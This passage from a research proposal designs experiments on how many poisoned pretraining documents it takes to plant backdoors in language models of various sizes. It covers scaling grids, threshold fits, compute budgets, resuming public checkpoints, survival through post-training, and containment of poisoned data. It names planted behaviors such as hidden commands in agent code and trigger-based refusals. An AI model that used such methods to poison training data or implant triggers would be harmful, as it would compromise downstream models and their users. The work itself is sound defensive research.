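The redundant check replaces a security flaw. Like a flaw, it has to fit the program, but clean models would rarely write it and a simple script can detect it, which removes most of the baseline problem. The drawback is that safety training may discourage vulnerable code but doesn't discourage redundant checks. The gardening refusals are therefore important because they give the set a behavior that later training opposes.

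The study should use the same kind of trigger and the same document length for all six behaviors, and each document should show the payload equally often. It should also try both declarations and demonstrations in at least one model before concluding that a behavior needs a large number of poisoned documents, because these two styles of poison gave very different results in the agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

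### A grid that separates model size from corpus size

The study could train models with 1, 4 and 13 billion parameters, each on corpora of 80, 260 and 800 billion tokens. These nine combinations run from 6 to 800 tokens per parameter. Taking logarithms turns the formula for the threshold into a linear one:

ln n* = ln K + u × ln D − v × ln N

A regression on Chinchilla-optimal models alone could estimate only u − v. The grid varies D and N independently, so a regression on it can estimate u and v separately.

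The grid would also test whether the threshold is a fixed number of documents plus a small share of the corpus. The largest share that fits the gibberish results would raise the threshold from about 140 documents on 80 billion tokens to about 580 on 800 billion, a fourfold rise that would be easy to detect.

Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates, so using one rate for every size can distort comparisons between them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, found that the best learning rate fell roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. Hu and colleagues used the same peak rate for all three of their models. Under the square-root rule, the rate for their largest model would have been about 2.6 times lower than the rate for their smallest,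 so part of the largest model's greater susceptibility may come from relatively large updates. The main grid should follow the rule, as a developer would, and one model size should also be trained at a higher and a lower rate.

### From success rates to a threshold

For each behavior and each combination of model and corpus, the researchers would train at several poison counts and fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the success rates:

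P(n) = b + (c − b) / (1 + (n₅₀/n)^s)

Here b is the rate at which a clean model shows the behavior, and c is the highest rate the backdoor reaches with any amount of poison. The number of poisoned documents at which the rate is halfway between b and c is n₅₀, and s measures how steeply the curve rises. The curve includes c because a small model that often writes broken code will never reach 100% on the code task. The threshold can then be the count at which the curve has risen 90% of the way from b to c, which is n₅₀ × 9^(1/s).

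For example, Lelle's classifier backdoors had average success rates of 31%, 73% and 94% at 15, 20 and 24 poisoned examples. A curve through these points, with b at 0 and c at 100%, has a midpoint of about 17 and a steepness of about 7.4. It reaches 90% at about 23 examples, and Lelle also calls the backdoor reliable from 23 examples up.

Precision depends on the spacing of the counts and the number of seeds. If each run either installs the backdoor or doesn't, then approximately

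standard error of ln n₅₀ ≈ √( ln q / (s × r) )

where q is the ratio between neighboring counts and r is the number of seeds at each count. With counts a factor of 1.5 apart, five seeds and a fairly shallow curve (s = 2), the standard error is 0.20, or about 20% of the threshold. With counts ten times apart and a single seed, the 95% interval extends about eightfold in each direction.

The search should start with a rough scan and then add finer counts, because a fine grid over every plausible count would be wasteful. The scan would use six counts, each four times the last, from 60 to about 60,000 documents. Eight finer counts, a factor of 1.5 apart, would then cover a 17-fold range around the point where the backdoor appeared. Souly and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with GPT-3.5. They ran most settings of the German task twice but added a third run for settings between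 30 and 60 poisoned examples, where results varied most.

With a standard error of 20% on each of the nine thresholds, the regression would estimate u to within about ±0.14 and v to within about ±0.13. If the power law held, extrapolating from 800 billion to 15 trillion tokens would then add uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in each direction.

The estimates are comparable only if a study uses the same measure of success at every size. Of the four *SilentCall* runs that differed only in their seed, two count as successes at a 90% cut-off and three at 85%. Some measures are also noisier than others. Tan and colleagues found that the share of responses beginning with "Sure" varied much less between runs than the share with harmful content. A study should therefore report a smooth measure, such as the probability the model gives to the payload, alongside the success rate of single responses.

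### Why one seed is not enough

Suppose three models of different sizes have the same threshold, and a researcher trains each one once with a number of poisoned documents that implants the backdoor half the time. There are eight equally likely patterns of success and failure. In two, the backdoor takes hold only in the larger models, which looks like evidence that scale makes poisoning easier, and in two others it takes hold only in the smaller models, which looks like evidence that scale makes it harder. The experiment has a 50% chance of showing a trend with model size where none exists.

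A single run that succeeds gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the true success probability. Even ten successes in twenty runs give an interval of 27% to 73%. Fitting one curve through all the document counts is much more efficient than estimating a probability at each count separately, because every run near the transition from failure to success helps locate it.

The success rates of the four *SilentCall* seeds differed by more than 75 percentage points. Sampling error on one model's success rate is at most about 3 points with 1,000 prompts, so more test prompts don't solve the problem. In that study's 161 runs, each larger set of poisoned examples contained all the smaller ones, which removes the noise from comparing unrelated sets. This design is worth copying, but particular examples can matter a great deal, as Paulo and colleagues found with bad career advice, so each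 seed should draw its own nested sets.

### The cost in compute

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent mixture-of-experts model, reports that pretraining used an average of 18% of each GPU's peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 4 × 10^14. The 4-billion-parameter run of Hu and colleagues took 4.5 days on 16 GPUs of another type, which implies nearly the same speed per GPU. The table uses the *Beam* figure and Chinchilla-optimal corpora.

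| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations for one run | GPU-hours for one run | GPU-hours for eight counts and five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | about 14,000 | about 560,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | about 400,000 | about 16 million |
| 400 billion | 8 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 | about 13 million | about 530 million |

A run at 70 billion parameters takes 29 times as much compute as one at 13 billion, and a run at 400 billion takes about 950 times as much. The last column covers a single behavior. By the same formula, training all 72 of Souly and colleagues' models took about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in total, less than half of one 70-billion-parameter run.

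Training all nine models in the grid once would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about as many as six training runs at 13 billion parameters. Testing every combination of six behaviors, eight poisoned-document counts and five seeds would multiply this by 240, to about 3 × 10^25 operations or 20 million GPU-hours. That is more compute than it takes to pretrain a 400-billion-parameter model.

Planting many backdoors in the same model would save most of this compute, much as Wei and colleagues put all their inserted texts into one corpus. Each poisoned run would contain 48 triggers, one for each combination of behavior and number of poisoned documents, and would yield a full set of curves. If the eight document counts ran from 100 to about 1,700, the poisoned documents would total about 30,000, or 0.06% of the smallest corpus. Five poisoned runs and one clean run for each combination of model and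 corpus would take about 500,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than one training run of a 70-billion-parameter model.

The backdoors in this design may interfere with each other. A model that has learned to switch to German after one trigger may need fewer documents to learn the same response to another, which would make the thresholds look too low. Researchers can check for this by training the smallest model with only one backdoor, which takes about 330 GPU-hours per run. Behaviors that turn out to need tens of thousands of documents would require separate runs, because their poisoned documents would otherwise dominate the smaller corpora.

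### Open models with public checkpoints

Researchers can also poison a large model without pretraining it themselves if its developer has published checkpoints and training data. As of late 2026, at least six open models with more than 30 billion parameters have both available.

Three of the six models belong to the *K2-Horizon* family. Two more are the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, whose token budgets appear in *Olmo 3* (2025). *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how well models write instructions, tested eight pretraining checkpoints of each of these two models. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists public checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before its first training step to the end of the main pretraining stage. The sixth is the larger Apertus model, from a group of Swiss universities and a national computing center. *Apertus 1.5*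 (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes its original training on text and a later extension to images and audio.

| Model | Parameters | Main pretraining tokens | Relevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | 6.5 trillion | Same size as Olmo 3, with an older data mix |
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | Checkpoints from step 0 |
| *K2-Horizon* 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | Same corpus as models with 3.7 and 7 billion parameters |
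| *K2-Horizon* 36B-A4B | 36 billion, 4.7 billion active | 22 trillion | Mixture-of-experts model trained on that corpus |
| *K2-Horizon* 375B-A23B | 376 billion, 24 billion active | 15 trillion | Largest of the six |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | Training that suppresses word-for-word memorization |

The *K2-Horizon* models suit this question especially well because four of them trained on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same batch size, so differences between them reflect size and architecture rather than the amount of clean text. They also kept their learning rates constant until the end of pretraining, so the updates are equally large at early and late checkpoints. Apertus was trained to suppress memorization, which could make a fixed command harder to plant, and results from it might not carry over to models trained in the usual way.

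Smaller models can cover the lower part of the size range. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared model sizes within a family, using checkpoints of OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and of Pythia models with up to 12 billion.

### What resumed training can measure

A batch in the 32-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* run held about 20 million tokens. Resuming that run for 250 batches with one poisoned document in each would take about 660 GPU-hours, 5% of the GPU time needed to train a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch. If developers release only a model's parameters, without the optimizer's internal state that was released for Pythia, researchers would have to rebuild that state. With the optimizer settings in *K2-Horizon*, the optimizer's averages cover roughly the last 20 batches, so training on about a hundred clean batches should be enough to rebuild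 them.

Such an experiment puts the documents far too close together. Spread over the whole 22-trillion-token corpus, 250 documents would be about 4,400 batches apart. If the model forgets some of the poison between documents, the resumed run will underestimate the threshold.

Researchers can measure forgetting directly by stopping the poisoning when a backdoor has partly formed, continuing training on clean text, and recording the payload's probability after 10, 100, 1,000 and 4,400 batches. At 32 billion parameters, the test would take about 12,000 GPU-hours, less than training one 13-billion-parameter model from scratch. If the payload's probability hardly falls over 4,400 batches, forgetting is unlikely to make the threshold rise with corpus size. If most of that probability disappears, a fixed number of poisoned documents will probably not be enough for a large corpus. This may be the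 most informative test for the compute it uses, because it reaches the corpus and model sizes in question.

Checkpoints can also show whether a complex behavior becomes easier to plant once the model has the underlying skill. In *How2Everything*, the OLMo 2 model's score for writing instructions rose from 1.8 at the earliest checkpoint to 17.7 at the end of pretraining. Planting the same behavior at successive checkpoints would vary skill while keeping model size fixed, though the amount of earlier clean training would also vary.

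Runs resumed from one checkpoint share the same starting parameters. New seeds can change the data order and the choice of poisoned documents, but not the original initialization, so the spread between these runs may be smaller than the spread between runs with different initializations.

### Late poisoning and fine-tuning

Poisoning only the last part of training is another way to save compute. OLMo 2 had a short second stage on selected data, called midtraining. Each branch trained the 32-billion-parameter model on roughly 0.1 trillion more tokens, which takes about as much compute as one 13-billion-parameter run from scratch. Poisoning this stage would test a plausible route for poison that passes a developer's quality filters. But a model has little time to forget poison that arrives so late, so the measured threshold may be lower than the one for documents scattered over the whole corpus.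 If the learning rate is falling by then, the measured threshold may instead be too high.

Fine-tuning a large model takes far less compute. A full *SilentCall* run took about 25 minutes on four GPUs, so the sweep of 161 runs took at most about 270 GPU-hours. That much compute is enough to measure many behaviors with many seeds. Fine-tuning can also be used to measure the effect of model size. Lelle repeated the classifier experiment on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the backdoor needed at most 15 poisoned examples to be reliable, compared with 23 at 1.5 billion parameters. If the threshold followed a power law in model size, v would be at least 0.28 for that backdoor.

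But fine-tuning can't show whether a few hundred documents still work among trillions of tokens, because the clean datasets are much too small. It also skips the later training that a pretraining backdoor has to survive. It is best used to rank the six behaviors by K, so that pretraining runs at 1 and 4 billion parameters can test whether the ranking holds. If it doesn't, thresholds from fine-tuning are weak evidence about poison on the web.

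### Baselines and measurements at every stage

Each combination of model and corpus needs a clean model that goes through the same training and answers the same test prompts, including those with triggers. The study also needs control documents that contain a trigger and ordinary text but no payload, since an unfamiliar string can disrupt a model by itself. For the three-step behavior, the clean model should also continue from the poisoned model's intermediate states. Researchers should check that the clean model can perform each behavior when openly asked.

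The study should take measurements at the end of pretraining, after any midtraining, at several points during supervised fine-tuning, and after preference training and reinforcement learning. Some developers also average the parameters of several checkpoints. *K2-Horizon*'s larger models began midtraining from such an average, and the final OLMo 2 model merged several midtraining branches. If only one branch was trained on the poisoned documents, merging might weaken the backdoor, so the study should test the model before and after merging.

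These extra stages add little compute. Post-training Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter agent took about 100 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,700 for pretraining.

### Results that would support each answer

Writing down the predictions before the experiment prevents researchers from fitting an explanation to whatever trend appears. The table uses a 95% interval for each exponent. The limit of 0.3 is the fastest growth for Chinchilla-optimal models that is consistent with the original gibberish experiments.

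| Measurement | A small fixed count carries over | The behavior sets the count | The count grows, or no count is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for the six behaviors in one model and corpus | All within about four times the threshold for gibberish | Some at least ten times higher than others | Some behaviors never appear, even at a 0.1% poison rate |
| Effect of more clean text (u) | Interval includes 0 and ends below 0.3 for every behavior | The same | Interval entirely above 0 for complex behaviors |
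| Growth in Chinchilla-optimal models (u − v) | Zero or negative for every behavior | Near zero for every behavior | Interval entirely above 0 for complex behaviors |
| Payload probability after 4,400 clean batches | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Mostly gone |
| Share of the backdoor left after post-training | The same or higher in larger models | Varies with the payload more than with size | Lower in larger models |

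Some outcomes would fit none of the columns. If the thresholds differed by a factor of five, the first two answers would differ only in degree. If the interval for u ran from −0.1 to 0.5, the result would be inconclusive and we would need more seeds. The threshold for the code change might also drop suddenly at the model size where programming ability appears, and a single exponent would then describe it poorly.

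The claim that no number of poisoned documents is enough needs the most support, because an attack can fail for many reasons. Experiments would have to show that the clean model can perform the behavior when asked, that both poison styles fail, and that the trigger doesn't raise the probability of the payload at any stage. Otherwise, the attack may have failed only because the experiment used the wrong documents.

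A confirmation experiment at 70 billion parameters should come last. One clean run and one poisoned run, with 48 backdoors in the poisoned one, would take about 800,000 GPU-hours. Results from the smaller grid would give a predicted threshold for each behavior in advance. If the measured thresholds fell well outside the predicted intervals, the power law would be wrong and could not be used to make forecasts for a model of 400 billion parameters.

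### Keeping the experiments safe

The harmless payloads remove the most obvious danger but not all of it. Reinforcement learning for agents runs the commands a model writes, so these models should work in sealed environments with only dummy files and no network connection. Scoring usually doesn't require running the commands. Hu and colleagues, for example, searched their agents' responses for the planted command and used a second model to judge whether it would have worked.

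The poisoned documents and their triggers should stay on the study's own machines, apart from any data that other projects use. If researchers posted them online, a crawler could collect them for a public corpus, and they could poison models outside the study. The team should delete the poisoned models once it has finished measuring them.

Researchers differ on how much to publish. Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data that could help an attacker, while Hu and colleagues made their code public. Souly and colleagues argue that publicity about poisoning helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before a defender inspects the data and the model. That argument supports publishing the measured thresholds, which developers can use to judge how much poison a filter may safely miss. It is much weaker for publishing the poisoned documents,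 and other teams could check the analysis without them if they had the success rate, seed and poison count of every run.
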